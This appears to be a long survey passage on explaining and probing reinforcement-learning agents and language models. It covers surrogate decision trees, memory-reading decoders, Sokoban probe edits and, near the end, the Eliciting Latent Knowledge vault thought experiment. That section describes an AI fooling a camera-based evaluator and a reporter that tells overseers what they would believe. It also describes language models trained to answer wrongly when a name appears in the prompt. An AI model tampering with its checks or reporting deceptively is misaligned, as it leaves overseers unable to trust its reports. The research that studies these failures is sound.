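A translator trained on human explanations may learn to imitate people. Wang, Yuan and colleagues (2019) raised this objection to the Frogger approach in *Verbal Explanations for Deep Reinforcement Learning Neural Networks* and tried to avoid the problem. Their agent was a deep reinforcement learning network that played the Atari game Ms. Pacman, in which the player eats dots while avoiding ghosts.

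The researchers started with object saliency maps rather than players' remarks. These maps show how much each object on the screen affects the network's choice. A group of people agreed on strict rules for turning the maps into sentences about Pacman's move, the objects it was chasing and the objects it was avoiding. Applying the rules to 30 games produced 19,419 labelled screens for training and 2,050 for testing.

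The researchers then trained a separate network to produce the sentences from the screens alone. Its encoder turns five consecutive frames into 90 small maps of visual features. A decoder generates the sentence word by word, using an attention mechanism that weights the features. In the most successful version, these weights change with each word, depending on the words before it.

The attention is therefore over the features of the network that writes the explanations, not those of the network that plays the game. The playing network affects the result only through the saliency maps used to make the training labels. If the attention highlights a ghost while the decoder writes "ghost", we can tell which part of the picture the explaining network used, but not whether the ghost influenced the agent's move.

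The labels also depend on human interpretation. A saliency map can indicate that a dot matters to the agent's choice, but the inference that "Pacman intends to eat the dot" comes from the labeling rules. Wang and colleagues reduced differences between annotators by applying one set of rules throughout, but those rules still reflect a human view of what the agent is doing.

The best version was 64% accurate on words for the direction of movement on new screens, compared with 88% on the training screens. It almost never mentioned cherries correctly, possibly because they appear rarely and move quickly. A reader who could see the agent's move would notice a wrong direction at once, but couldn't use the move in the same way to check what the agent was chasing.

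### Turning a policy into a decision tree

Another approach is to build a simple model that behaves like the agent, called a surrogate, and explain that model instead. In *Understanding Your Agent*, Zhang, Guo and colleagues (2023) used a decision tree, which reaches its answer through a series of yes-or-no checks. Their method has three steps.

1. Train a tree to copy the agent. The aim is to find the tree π that minimizes the average loss E[L(s, a, π)], where s is a situation, a is the agent's action in it, and L penalizes the tree for choosing differently. A tree trained only on the agent's own play may make a small mistake and end up in situations it has no examples of. An algorithm called DAgger deals with this by repeatedly adding situations that the tree itself gets into, with the agent's choices there as the correct answers.
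2. Take the decision to be explained and follow the tree from its root to the leaf that gives the action. The checks along the way form the decision path.
3. Put the path into words with a template and give it to a language model, together with a description of the environment and some examples. The language model then writes the explanation.

The researchers tested the method on a simulated search-and-rescue task with 20 rooms. An engineer clears rubble that may hide victims, and a medic rescues the victims. The agents followed one of three strategies: exploring every room before going back to help, helping as soon as they found something to do, or moving along a fixed route and ignoring rubble and victims.

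Some moves fit more than one strategy. In one situation, the engineer goes east, which could mean it is looking for unexplored rooms or heading to rubble. Only the next move would show which, but the decision path can reveal it earlier. Most of the checks on that path concern unexplored rooms if the engineer explores first, and rubble if it helps at once.

Zhang and colleagues compared this method with two alternatives. One gave the language model a sample of the agent's past situations and actions instead of the path, and the other gave it only the current situation. The table shows how often each method's explanation identified the right strategy and how often the language model then predicted the agent's next action. For the first two strategies, the table covers only moves that fit both strategies, with 20 cases each.

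| Agent's strategy | Measure | Decision path | Past actions | Current situation only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explore first | Strategy identified | 90% | 0% | 0% |
| Explore first | Next action predicted | 90% | 5% | 30% |
| Help at once | Strategy identified | 90% | 60% | 70% |
| Help at once | Next action predicted | 85% | 80% | 80% |
| Fixed route | Strategy identified | 80% | 5% | 0% |
| Fixed route | Next action predicted | 40% | 65% | 35% |

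Without the path, the language model's explanations tended to reflect an assumption that the agent would help at once, as a sensible rescuer might. They worked when the assumption was true and failed completely when the agent was exploring. Like the Frogger generators, the model supplied reasons a person might have, but here the researchers knew the agent's real strategy and could count the errors.

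The fixed route shows that a language model can predict an agent's actions well without explaining them correctly. Given a sample of past actions, the model could tell that the agent mostly moved north and south, and it predicted 65% of the next actions correctly. Yet it identified the strategy in only 5% of cases and never gave the correct reason for the next action. When given the decision path instead, it usually identified the strategy but had too little information to predict the next step.

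Decision paths also reduced hallucination, meaning false statements or faulty reasoning in the explanation. Depending on the strategy and situation, hallucination rates were between 0% and 15% with the path and between 12% and 60% with the current situation alone. When the language model was given past actions, the rate for the fixed-route strategy was 57%. More information about the agent could therefore make explanations worse if it was in a form the language model could not interpret well.

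### Whether the explanations helped people

In the 2023 study, 40 participants gave 1,106 answers about which of two explanations was more helpful. They preferred explanations based on the decision path over those based on past actions, and did not prefer a human expert's explanations over the path-based ones. About half of the explanations based on past actions contained a hallucination, but this made no significant difference to participants' preferences.

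*Model-Agnostic Policy Explanations with Large Language Models* (Zhang, Guo and colleagues, 2025) later tested understanding more directly. Twenty-nine participants saw part of an agent's route without being told its strategy. They predicted the next action, read an explanation and then predicted again. With an explanation based on the decision path, the odds of a correct prediction were about 4 times as high as with no explanation. Someone who would otherwise be right half the time would then be right about 80% of the time. The odds were also 14 times as high as with explanations based on past actions, and 18 times as high as with the decision path put into words by a template. They did not differ significantly from the odds with a human expert's explanations.

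Taken at face value, these ratios imply that people did worse with the two weaker kinds of explanation than with none. The template contained the same decision path as the successful explanations, so people benefited from the path only after the language model had reworked it.

Participants did not significantly prefer the path-based explanations to those based on past actions, even though the path-based ones led to much better predictions. In interviews, some said they knew an explanation did not fit the agent's strategy but liked it anyway, because it could have been right for a different agent. Participants preferred the human expert's explanations to the path-based ones, although both helped them equally well.

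Participants could not reliably detect hallucinations either. Zhang and colleagues found no significant relationship between the explanations that people marked as containing errors and those that actually did. They conclude that developers should prevent hallucinations at the source rather than rely on users to find them.

These experiments are a favourable test for decision trees because the agents followed hand-written strategies. This gave the researchers access to the agents' true intentions but also made the agents unusually easy to copy. A policy that checks for rubble and unexplored rooms is already much like a decision tree, but a network like AlphaZero's may not be. The method also needs structured inputs such as "rubble in room 3", so it does not currently work on images. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the explanations are not guaranteed to show the agent's actual decision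 process. In their view, an explanation only has to be faithful enough to be useful, much as people predict what their pets will do from a rough idea of what the animals want.

### Summarizing a whole policy

A decision path explains one action, but a user may want to know how an agent behaves in general. *From Actions to Words* (Admoni, Hallak and colleagues, 2025) introduced SySLLM, which uses a language model to summarize an agent's behavior. A program first describes each of the agent's observations and actions in words. The language model then looks for patterns in these descriptions, usually from 50 episodes. The researchers applied SySLLM to seven agents in MiniGrid, a collection of small grid worlds, and two in Crafter, a simplified version of Minecraft.

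To check the summaries, experts in reinforcement learning watched two minutes of video of each agent and wrote their own summaries. On average, SySLLM's summaries covered 84.0% of the experts' points, and the experts agreed with 83.9% of SySLLM's points, with partial matches counted as half in both figures. Every expert rejected the claim that an agent "frequently checks for walls". An agent can avoid walls without checking for them, so the claim adds a mental process to the behaviour. Because the experts saw only the videos, their agreement shows only that the summaries describe what an observer would see, not that they describe what the agent represents.

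In a further study, 192 people compared the summaries with videos of selected moments in the agent's play, and 75.5% thought the text was better for understanding the agent. But when they had to identify which of three agents a summary described, text and video did not differ significantly. Some participants liked the text because it explained why the agent acted as it did. One believed it revealed the "strategies and code" the agent was using, although the language model had seen neither the agent's code nor its network.

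### Turning explanations back into a policy

The most demanding way to check an explanation of behaviour is to follow it and see what happens. Terra, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) did this with template-based explanations in *Textual Explanations and Their Evaluations for Reinforcement Learning Policy*. Their method divides each measurement into levels such as "low" and "high", groups the situations in which the agent takes a given action, and finds the levels they share. It then produces a sentence of the form "I do this action when the speed is low and the position is high", usually with several such conditions joined by "or".

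Each condition then becomes a rule for an action, weighted by the fraction of times the agent took that action when the condition held. If a condition held in 200 recorded situations and the agent pushed left in 150 of them, the rule for pushing left has a weight of 0.75. In a new situation, the output is the action with the highest total weight among the rules whose conditions hold. If no condition holds, the output is based on the nearest condition.

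Five levels per measurement gave the best match with the agents' choices, at 80% across four tasks, while two levels gave 75%. The extra levels also made the explanations longer, raising the average number of conditions from about 15 to 20. Terra and colleagues also tried having three language models put the filtered data into words, but the models left out some information.

Rules can match most of an agent's choices and still perform badly. In CartPole, the agent keeps a pole upright by pushing a cart left or right. In tests with two levels, the rules matched the agent's choices 73% of the time but earned only 17% of the best reward. With two possible actions, guessing would match about half of the choices. The reward was probably low because a few wrong pushes are enough to bring the pole down. In MountainCar, where a car has to build up speed to climb a hill, the best rules matched 94%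 of choices and could complete the task in some episodes. Readers have more reason to trust those rules because they have been shown to work.

### When two agents act alike for different reasons

Suppose two agents choose every action with the same probability in every situation. Any record of states and actions is then equally likely to have come from either agent. A method that uses only such records will produce the same explanations for both, apart from chance differences, no matter how good its language model is. If the agents act for different reasons, an explanation that states a specific reason must be wrong for at least one of them.

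The agent in the T-shaped corridor is such a case. At the junction, it could remember either the lamp's colour or a turn it has already chosen, and it would behave the same way. The difference matters for understanding what the agent remembers, but not for predicting what it does there.

A more dangerous case is two agents that behave alike in every recorded situation but differently elsewhere. In CoinRun's training levels, the coin was always at the right-hand end. A decision tree could therefore copy the agent perfectly by checking either where the coin is or whether the level continues to the right, and the training data would give no reason to prefer one check over the other. The language model would probably name the coin as the agent's goal because that seems more natural, just as it assumed that a rescuer would help at once.

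Better data can solve this problem. If researchers move the coin and record what the agent does, a new tree fitted to those records will show that the coin has little influence. But someone must first think of moving the coin. Reading the activations could in principle reveal the difference from the training levels alone, which would be a clear advantage over any surrogate.

An agent's memory is also hard for a surrogate to capture. The corridor's junction looks the same after either lamp, so if both colours are equally common, a tree that receives only the current view can predict at most half of the turns. With the lamp's colour as an extra input, it would predict 92% of them. The lamp would then appear in the tree's explanation because an experimenter had thought to add its colour.

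States and actions also leave out the agent's own estimate of how well it is doing. An observer who also had the rewards could calculate the corridor agent's average return, but could not tell whether the agent's value estimate matches it. A tree that copies only the actions would also not show that, in CoinRun, what guided the agent's actions differed from what raised its value estimate.

Surrogates are still a strong baseline for predicting behaviour. In the rescue task, explanations from a decision tree helped people predict an agent's next move about as well as explanations from a human expert did, and producing them did not require examining the agent's network. A fair test of an activation translator would give one group of readers the translator's sentences and another group a surrogate's explanations, then compare how well each group predicts the agent's actions in situations unlike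 those in the record.

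## Asking questions of an exploring agent's memory

An explanation based only on states and actions can't show what an agent still remembers after the evidence has left its view. In *Probing Emergent Semantics in Predictive Agents via Question Answering*, Das, Carnevale and colleagues (2020) let an agent explore a room full of objects and trained a second network, the decoder, to answer English questions directly from the agent's hidden state. Earlier researchers had usually trained a separate probe for each property, but this decoder covered many properties because the question specified which one to look for. QUEEN, a language model that reads a chess network, also learns from questions.

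### The room, the agent and the decoder

The agent moves through a simulated L-shaped room, which it sees in first-person images of 96×72 pixels. Each episode lasts 900 steps and has a new random arrangement of 2 to 20 objects. The objects come in 50 shapes (chairs, teddies, buses and so on) and 10 colours. The agent earns a reward of 1 the first time it visits each object, and once it has visited them all, the rewards become available again. This encourages the agent to explore the whole room but gives it little reason to remember details such as the colour of a chair.

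An image-processing network compresses each image into a vector and passes it to a two-layer LSTM, a type of recurrent network, with 256 units per layer. The decoder is another LSTM, which starts from the agent's hidden state instead of a blank one. It receives the question at each of 12 steps, and a small network turns its final state into a one-word answer.

The simulator generates the questions and correct answers from its own record of the room. Das and colleagues scored the answers at the last step of the episode, when the object in question might be far out of view. The simulator provides something close to parallel data, but its correct answers describe the room, and the agent's memory may represent the room wrongly or not at all.

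### Why the decoder must not train the agent

Training traces an error back to the weights that contributed to it and produces a list of adjustments called the gradient. If the gradient from a wrong answer continued through the decoder into the agent, it would change the agent's weights too. The agent would learn to store colours and shapes because the questions were about them, and the decoder would then find information that its own training had put there.

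Das and colleagues prevented this with a stop-gradient, which blocks the gradient between the two networks, so the decoder could learn to read the agent's memory but could not change it.

For comparison, they trained an agent without the block, which correctly named the shape of an object of a given colour 96% of the time. This showed that the images contained enough information to answer the question and that an LSTM of this size could retain it. If an agent with the block did much worse, its own training had probably not led it to store the information in a readable form.

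### Two ways of predicting the future

Das and colleagues compared an agent trained only on the exploration reward with two agents that also learned to predict what they would see. The gradients from these predictions flowed into the agent, so they could shape its memory. In both agents, a simulation network started from the agent's hidden state and received the actions the agent took next, but no new images. After up to 16 steps, the network's state had to contain useful information about what the agent saw at that step.

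One agent used action-conditional contrastive predictive coding (CPC), which Guo, Azar and colleagues (2018) introduced in *Neural Predictive Belief Representations*. In CPC, a classifier receives the simulated state and an encoded image, and predicts whether the image is the agent's true future view or one taken from elsewhere in the data. The other agent used SimCore, from *Shaping Belief States with Generative Environment Models for RL* by Gregor, Rezende and colleagues (2019), which instead generates the pixels of the future image.

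Gregor and colleagues argue that predicting several steps ahead is important. The next image usually looks much like the last few, so a network can predict it with little use of memory. To predict the view after the agent turns around, the network needs a record of what is behind the agent.

### Which questions the memories could answer

The table gives the percentage of correct answers. The question-only baseline received blank images, so it could only guess from the wording and how common each answer was. The last column is for the agent trained without the stop-gradient. The comparison questions came in two versions, about colours and about shapes, and their row gives both scores.

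| Question | Question only | Exploration reward only | CPC | SimCore | No stop-gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colour of a given shape | 10 | 10 | 8 | 81 | 81 |
| Shape of the object of a given colour | 4 | 4 | 6 | 72 | 96 |
| Colour of a shape near another shape | 9 | 9 | 10 | 59 | 72 |
| Shape of a coloured object near another shape | 4 | 4 | 6 | 30 | 41 |
| Number of objects of a given colour | 24 | 38 | 39 | 57 | 57 |
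| Number of objects of a given shape | 24 | 34 | 39 | 39 | 45 |
| Whether a given shape is present | 63 | 54 | 64 | 72 | 60 |
| Whether two numbers of objects are equal | 49, 70 | 53, 70 | 50, 70 | 56, 73 | 51, 76 |
| Average | 29 | 31 | 32 | 60 | 63 |

The raw scores are misleading unless they are compared with the guessing scores in the first column. SimCore scored 73% on one of the comparison questions, where guessing scored 70%, and 72% on shapes, where guessing scored 4%. SimCore's advantage over guessing was about 70 points for colours and shapes, 26 to 50 for spatial relations, 15 to 33 for counting, 9 for presence and 3 to 7 for comparisons.

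The agent trained only on the exploration reward visited the objects successfully, but the decoder could not recover their colours or shapes from its memory at all. The decoder was somewhat better than chance at counting the objects. This may be because the agent also receives its last reward as an input, and the number of objects affects when rewards arrive.

The CPC agent explored as well as the SimCore agent but answered hardly any more questions than the agent without predictions. Its memory still held some information about the room, since a different decoder could reconstruct a view from above more accurately from it than from the memory of the agent without predictions. Gregor and colleagues had found that a contrastive loss like CPC's made an agent's position easy to decode but its surroundings hard to decode. They suggest that knowing the exact location is often enough to tell one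 image from another, so the network never has to form a map. *SkyNet* (2026) reports a similar dependence on training in a planning agent for a card game. A linear probe predicted the hidden cards better than a constant guess only when extra training tasks had shaped the agent's representation, and the improvement was modest.

The agent without the stop-gradient is an imperfect upper limit, because it did worse than SimCore and slightly worse than guessing on whether a shape was present. This is possibly because it had to learn to explore and to answer many questions at the same time. The other agents ranked in the same order in a second environment, a rectangular room with six objects, even though Das and colleagues changed none of the training settings.

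Das and colleagues also tested whether the decoder had only memorized color-object pairs. They removed some pairs, such as blue tables, from its training questions but kept blue cars and green tables. The decoder did somewhat worse on the missing pairs than on the ones it had trained on, but far better than chance, so it must have learned something about blue and about tables separately. They treat this as only circumstantial evidence that the agent's memory also keeps the two separate.

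### How much of the answer comes from the decoder

A right answer depends on both the agent's memory and the decoder. SimCore's accuracy rose as Das and colleagues increased the number of decoder steps from 1 to 12, then fell when they added more. With a powerful decoder, the memory might hold only a list of objects, and the decoder might count the chairs and tables and compare the totals. The answer "Yes, there are as many chairs as tables" would then be true and based on the agent's memory, even though the agent had never computed the comparison.

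An agent that stored every image it had seen would have all the answers in memory without having worked out any of them. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) makes the general point that if a representation loses no information, a sufficiently powerful probe with enough data can learn any task from it.

Their remedy is to give the same probe a control task, which has random labels. They probed a language model for parts of speech, such as noun and verb. For the control task, they gave every word in the vocabulary a random part of speech and kept it the same wherever the word appeared. No linguistic knowledge helps with this, so the probe has to memorize the labels. The difference between the two accuracies is the probe's selectivity:

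selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

A probe with one hidden layer scored 97.3% on the real task and 92.8% on the control task, so its selectivity was only 4.5 points. A linear probe scored 97.2% and 71.2%, a selectivity of 26.0 points. The two were almost equally accurate on the real task, but the linear probe's result is much better evidence about the language model, because the larger probe could learn almost any labelling.

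Control tasks also have problems. In *Probing via Prompting* (2022), one method scored 74.48% on random labels, which made it appear the least selective of those compared, although a different test had suggested the opposite. The paper questions whether success on random labels comes entirely from the probe. The representation also contributes, since a probe must identify a word to look up its random label.

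The random labels also have to preserve the shortcut a probe might take. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) used probes to predict whether transplanting a hidden state from a language model's step-by-step reasoning would succeed. Transplants of early states succeeded more often, so a probe could do well just by detecting how early a state was. The researchers therefore shuffled the labels only among states from the same position. All 50 main probes still did better on the real labels than on the shuffled ones.

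In the room, the comparison between agents partly serves as a control task. The same kind of decoder, whatever its depth, stayed at chance on colours and shapes when given the memory of the agent trained only to explore. The decoder therefore needed information from SimCore's memory to produce SimCore's answers. This does not show how much of the counting and comparing the decoder did itself.

### When the agent is mistaken

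The decoder is also trained to describe the true state of the room, not what the agent takes it to be. If the agent has mistaken a red chair for a green one but its memory retains some trace of the true colour, training rewards the decoder for answering "red". Neither a weaker decoder nor a control task solves this problem.

For example, after a green lamp, the corridor agent's hidden state at the junction is (0.7, −0.3, 0.5), and it goes left 92% of the time. Suppose a fault in its network produces (0.7, −0.3, 0.6) whenever the lamp is red but dim. The policy uses only the first two numbers, so the agent still goes left 92% of the time, which is now the wrong way. A decoder trained on the lamp's true colour would learn that 0.6 in third place means red. It would output "red", and anyone relying on that output would expect the agent to turn right.

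A decoder trained on the true answers can still reveal what an agent doesn't know, because information missing from the agent's memory can't improve the decoder's predictions. Guo and colleagues trained a decoder to predict an agent's position in a grid where the agent could see only a small area around itself. While the agent saw nothing distinctive, the decoder spread its prediction over many squares. When the top wall came into view at step 32, the prediction narrowed to three neighbouring squares. Such a decoder is much less suited to revealing the agent's mistakes, because it learns to correct any that it can detect.

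A similar problem arises when models state their own beliefs. In a comparison method from *Lazy Agents Answer Against Their Own Beliefs* (2026), a model writes down its beliefs before acting, and a second model assigns a reward by checking them against the true hidden state. The paper notes that this rewards a true claim even when the agent's evidence does not support it.

One alternative is to train the probe on what an ideal reasoner would believe given the same evidence. *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context* (2026) studies sequences for which such beliefs can be calculated exactly. When the researchers replaced the belief encoded in a language model's activations with a different one, the model's predictions moved towards what the new belief implied. Inserting a random belief as a control had no such effect. But an agent that reasons badly will not believe what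 an ideal reasoner would.

For plans, the agent's later behaviour is a better source of labels. Bush and colleagues labelled their Sokoban agent's activations with the moves it later made, whether or not they were good ones. Training on these labels does not reward a probe for describing a better plan than the agent's. There is no equally direct record of what an agent believed about a room.

### Whether the agent uses the information

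Even if the agent's memory contains the right answer, the agent may not act on it. The faulty corridor agent retains a trace of the red lamp, but its policy ignores that trace. Researchers can test for this with a causal intervention, in which they change the activations so that the probe gives a different answer and check whether the agent's behaviour changes to match. In the faulty agent, changing the third number from 0.6 to 0.5 would switch the decoder's answer from "red" to "green" without affecting the turn. Das and colleagues' accuracies show what a decoder could extract from the memory, but not whether the agent used it.

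Bush and colleagues intervened on the memory of their Sokoban agent. They built levels with a short route, which the agent normally took, and a long one. A linear probe has a vector of weights for each possible answer. The researchers added the vector for the answer "never" to the memory of squares on the short route, and the vector for the appropriate direction to the memory at the start of the long route. When they did this in the last layer, the agent took the long route and solved the level in 98.8% of trials, compared with 27.8% for random vectors of similar size. In levels where the long route was for pushing a box, the figures were 80.6% and 4.1%.

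*Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* applied a more precise edit to harder levels. It measured how well each probe predicted and how often editing along the probe changed the agent's action as intended. The best-case column counts an edit as successful if at least one of the possible alternatives worked.

| What the probe predicts | F1 score (%) | Average effect of edits (%) | Best-case effect (%) |
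|---|---|---|---|
| Direction of box movements | 86.4 | 49.3 | 82.5 |
| Direction of the agent's movements | 72.3 | 7.1 | 20.7 |
| Next box | 74.2 | 5.5 | 15.1 |
| Next target | 54.3 | 4.6 | 13.2 |

The probe for the next box predicted about as well as the probe for the agent's direction and nearly as well as the probe for boxes, but editing along it had little effect. A sentence such as "The agent will push the left-hand box next" could therefore be a good prediction even though changing the information behind it would rarely change what the agent does.

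Failed edits are weaker evidence than successful ones. The edits changed the memory only at the current square of the box, target or agent, so the rest of the memory still contained the old plan. Strong edits could also disrupt the network and cause random actions.

A later study of this agent, *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* by Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), suggests that the probes had missed part of the mechanism. The agent's memory consists of 96 grids of numbers, called channels. Taufeeque and colleagues inspected them one at a time and identified 59 that stored future paths. A high number on a square in a "right" channel, for example, meant that the agent or a box would move right from there. Preventing these channels from carrying information between steps reduced the share of levels solved by 57.6%, compared with 10.5% for the other 37 channels. Doing the same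 to 37 randomly chosen path channels still reduced it by 41.3%.

Direct edits to the channels for the agent's own movements changed its action 53.2% of the time, compared with 20.7% for edits along the probe's direction, so the information had more influence than the probe results suggested. The 53.2% may still be an underestimate, because these channels matter only when the agent is not pushing a box, and the test included moves when it was pushing one.

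### Right answers and wrong actions

Recent experiments have found a similar gap in language models that act as agents. These models' policies come mainly from training on text, so the results are not direct evidence about agents like SimCore's. In *Represented but Not Used*, Luo, Pan and colleagues (2026) had three language models navigate small grids while seeing only the neighbouring cells. A linear probe ranked the four possible moves by the length of the remaining route on the part of the map revealed so far. Depending on the model, the probe picked the best move while the model picked a worse one in 34.2% to 58.3% of situations. The reverse happened in at most 1.8%.

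Luo and colleagues conclude that the models often represent which move is better without using that information reliably. But they trained the probe on the correct rankings, so it may have combined facts about walls and distances into a ranking that the model never formed. They also acknowledge that their measure of value may not be the one the models use. Edits along the probe's direction had limited and inconsistent effects on the models' choices. An edit learned from how activations change when an action's value changes had more consistent effects. In a simulated web shop, it raised one model's average reward from 0.358 to 0.452.

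In *The belief-action gap in language model agents*, Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured the mismatch in another way. Their agent, gpt-oss-20b, had to collect a key, open a door and reach a goal. They used probes to estimate its belief about the current state, s, and inferred from its choices how much it valued each outcome. The belief–action gap is then

R = maxₐ E[v(s, a)] − E[v(s, a*)]

where a* is the action the agent took, v(s, a) is the inferred value of the state that action a leads to, and the averages are over the decoded belief. R is zero if no other action would have been better given that belief. On average, it fell from 0.467 before the model reasoned in text to 0.268 afterwards. Over the same period, the probe's accuracy at naming the agent's exact square fell from 34.8% to 13.1%. The model's actions thus became more consistent with the decoded belief while its location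 became harder to decode.

Transplanting reasoning text from another decision strongly redirected the model's action, but Okcu and colleagues gained little control by editing its activations. They also asked the model direct questions about its surroundings. In three cases where it walked into a wall, it correctly answered that the way was blocked, so someone relying on those answers would have expected it to go somewhere else.

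## When people cannot check the answers: the vault thought experiment

Das and colleagues could train their decoder on correct answers because the simulator kept a record of the room. No such record exists for a system that acts in the real world, so people have to supply the answers, which they can do only when they can tell what happened. In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) asked whether a model trained on such answers would still answer honestly in cases that people cannot judge. Their report for the Alignment Research Center develops the problem through a thought experiment about a vault and contains no experiments.

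### The predictor and the reporter

The vault holds a diamond. It has a camera and a large number of devices for stopping thieves, which are too complicated for people to operate. An AI system operates them in three steps:

1. A network called the predictor receives the video so far and a possible sequence of actions. It outputs the video that the camera would record next.
2. Another model, trained on people's ratings, scores how good the predicted video looks.
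3. A search tries many sequences of actions, and the system carries out one with a high score.

The score depends only on what the camera will show. Putting a picture of the diamond in front of the lens can therefore score as well as stopping the thief. People could install more cameras, but a system that can make more complex plans might defeat those too.

To predict the false picture accurately, the predictor must somehow take into account that the camera will no longer be recording the room. Christiano and colleagues call this latent knowledge, information that the predictor uses but that does not appear in its output. They propose extracting it with a reporter, a second network that takes the predictor's internal state and a question in English and outputs an answer. If the reporter answered "No" to "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?", people could reject the plan without understanding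 how the tampering worked.

People train the reporter on cases they can judge with confidence. For example, a weak AI could operate the vault, so any tampering would be obvious. They hope the reporter will also answer correctly when a much stronger AI operates the vault.

### Why two reporters fit the same answers

Christiano and colleagues assume, for simplicity, that the predictor and the human viewer each reason with a Bayes net, a set of variables linked by probabilities. The two nets have different variables. The predictor's might represent what is at every point in space, while the viewer's represent whether the diamond is in the vault, in a thief's bag or abroad.

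One possible reporter, the direct translator, converts the predictor's variables into the human ones. It finds where the predictor places the diamond and checks which of the person's options covers that point. Another possible reporter, the human simulator, uses only the video and the actions from the predictor and infers what a person who saw them would conclude. It has learned what people say, like the Frogger generators trained on players' remarks. The table shows how each reporter would answer "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?"

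| What happens | What the video shows | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody enters | The diamond | Yes | Yes |
| A thief takes the diamond in plain view | An empty pedestal | No | No |
| A thief visibly tapes a photograph over the lens and takes the diamond | A hand, then a photograph of the diamond | No | No |
| A thief secretly replaces the camera's signal and takes the diamond | The diamond | No | Yes |

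The first three cases could all appear in training, where both reporters match the human answers perfectly. Training error therefore gives no reason to prefer the translator.

The translator and the simulator differ only in the last case. Suppose the predictor's state implies a 98% probability that the diamond is gone. The translator answers "No". A person who sees the diamond and nothing unusual might put the chance of a hidden trick at 1%, so the simulator answers "Yes". People relying on the simulator would approve the plan, and the system would have as much incentive to tamper with the camera as it had without a reporter.

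Mistakes in the training answers make the problem worse. If a person misses a theft and labels the case "Yes", the simulator reproduces the mistake and the translator does not, so the simulator has the lower training error.

### Proposed remedies and their counterexamples

Christiano and colleagues test each remedy by describing a situation in which it would fail. They reject a remedy if they can conceive of even one failure, however unlikely, because they want a method that works whatever the predictor has learned.

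One remedy is to have a human operator tamper with the vault in ways that another person would miss, and then supply the correct answers for training. This would rule out a reporter that simulates an ordinary viewer. But training could still produce a reporter that simulates a viewer who checks for every trick a person could think of. That reporter would fail only when the AI used a trick that depended on physics no person understood.

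Another remedy is to penalize complexity, so that training minimizes

total loss = error on the questions + λ × complexity of the reporter

where λ sets the strength of the penalty. As both reporters have the same error, the simpler one has the lower total. This should be the translator, which needs only a rule for each human concept, while the simulator needs a whole model of human reasoning. But the simulator's complexity depends only on people, and the translator's can grow with the predictor. If the predictor represents the vault as atoms or fields, even a rule for finding a diamond could be very long. With a large enough predictor, the penalty would favour the simulator.

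Training could also penalize a reporter for relying on results that the predictor computes late. The translator can answer as soon as the predictor has computed that the thief takes the diamond. The simulator has to wait for the finished video, because a late clue, such as a fake screen tearing, would change what a person believes. This penalty can fail if the thief first rigs the camera to show the diamond whatever happens, and will steal it only if nobody can notice. Once the camera is rigged, people are certain to believe the diamond is safe, but whether the thief will take it is still uncertain. A reporter can therefore finish before the translator by answering "Yes" as soon as *either* the diamond is safe *or* people will believe it is.

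Another option is to check the reporter's answers for consistency. Suppose two cases have nearly identical actions and videos, but the tampering is visible in only one of them. A simulator would report tampering only in that case, which would look suspicious. But training against such inconsistencies could produce a reporter that gives whatever answers pass the checks. Since the checks depend on what people understand, passing them might take a fixed amount of computation, while direct translation takes more as the predictor grows. Christiano and colleagues consider this argument far from conclusive, and think there may be a check that makes honest answers much easier to compute.

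In a later prize competition, the Alignment Research Center evaluated 30 proposals from 25 people and awarded $70,000 to eight of them. In 2021, Christiano put the chance that a worst-case solution is possible at perhaps 50%.

### How likely the worst case is

In *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) proved a formal version of part of this argument. They define an honest answer as the most probable one according to the agent's own model of the world, so a mistaken agent can answer honestly and still be wrong. Their equivalent of the human simulator is the evaluation simulator, which gives the best guess of whoever or whatever evaluates the answers.

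Suppose the evaluator is always right during training but would be wrong in some situation outside it. Honest agents and evaluation simulators can then both earn the maximum reward in training. A training method that does not favor one equally capable agent over another may therefore produce either kind. If the evaluator instead makes mistakes during training, and those mistakes follow a learnable pattern, every agent that maximizes its reward in all conditions is an evaluation simulator.

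If the evaluator makes no mistakes in training, the theorem shows only that dishonesty is possible, not how likely it is. The theorem also assumes that people and the agent divide the world into the same variables, so it does not cover cases where their variables differ, which is the cause of most of the trouble in the vault.

Those who expect honest answers in practice can reply that real training favors some solutions over others. Harris, Corra and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation-Conditioned Training*, summarize the evidence that neural networks tend to learn simple functions first. If a network already represents what is true, learning to report it may be simpler than also learning where people make mistakes. In earlier experiments, strong language models trained on a weaker model's answers corrected some of its errors.

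Christiano and colleagues found it plausible that direct translation would be the natural way to answer, since the predictor has already inferred what is going on. They describe two optimistic views. In the first, ordinary training produces honest reporters, and no serious mismatch arises between human and machine concepts. In the second, the problem affects only superintelligent systems, and weaker systems that people can still supervise will help solve it first.

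The optimists' case seems strongest for questions like the one about the diamond. A predictor often needs to track the diamond to predict later video, so its state probably contains something close to the human concept. This is less likely for a concept that matters to people but does little to improve predictions.

Preferring simpler reporters can also select the wrong one. Harris and colleagues note that systematic errors in people's feedback can reward simple but undesirable rules, such as agreeing with the user. Christiano and colleagues focus on the worst case because a method that works on today's systems might fail with little warning soon after AI surpasses human ability.

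### Tests on language models trained to answer wrongly

The experiments on this question have used language models, not agents that play games or control robots. Honest translation is probably easier to find in language models, because they learn from human text and are likely to represent many human concepts. A network like AlphaZero learns only from its own games, so it cannot pick up human concepts from text.

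Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, trained eight language models on each of 12 sets of questions, giving 96 models. They trained the models to answer correctly when the prompt contained the name Alice and to make a specific kind of mistake when it contained Bob. In the addition questions, for example, the Bob answer accepted a sum only if its first digit was one too high.

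The researchers then trained linear probes on the models' activations for Alice's easiest questions and tested them on Bob's hardest ones. This imitates the vault, where people can label only easy cases whose answers they trust. A probe could succeed in training by detecting either the truth or what the model was about to output, because the two differ only for Bob.

They scored the probes by AUROC, the probability that a probe ranks a randomly chosen true case above a false one. Guessing gives 0.5. They then calculated how much of the gap between a probe trained on Bob's mistakes and one trained on the truth each method recovered:

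recovered gap = (AUROC − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

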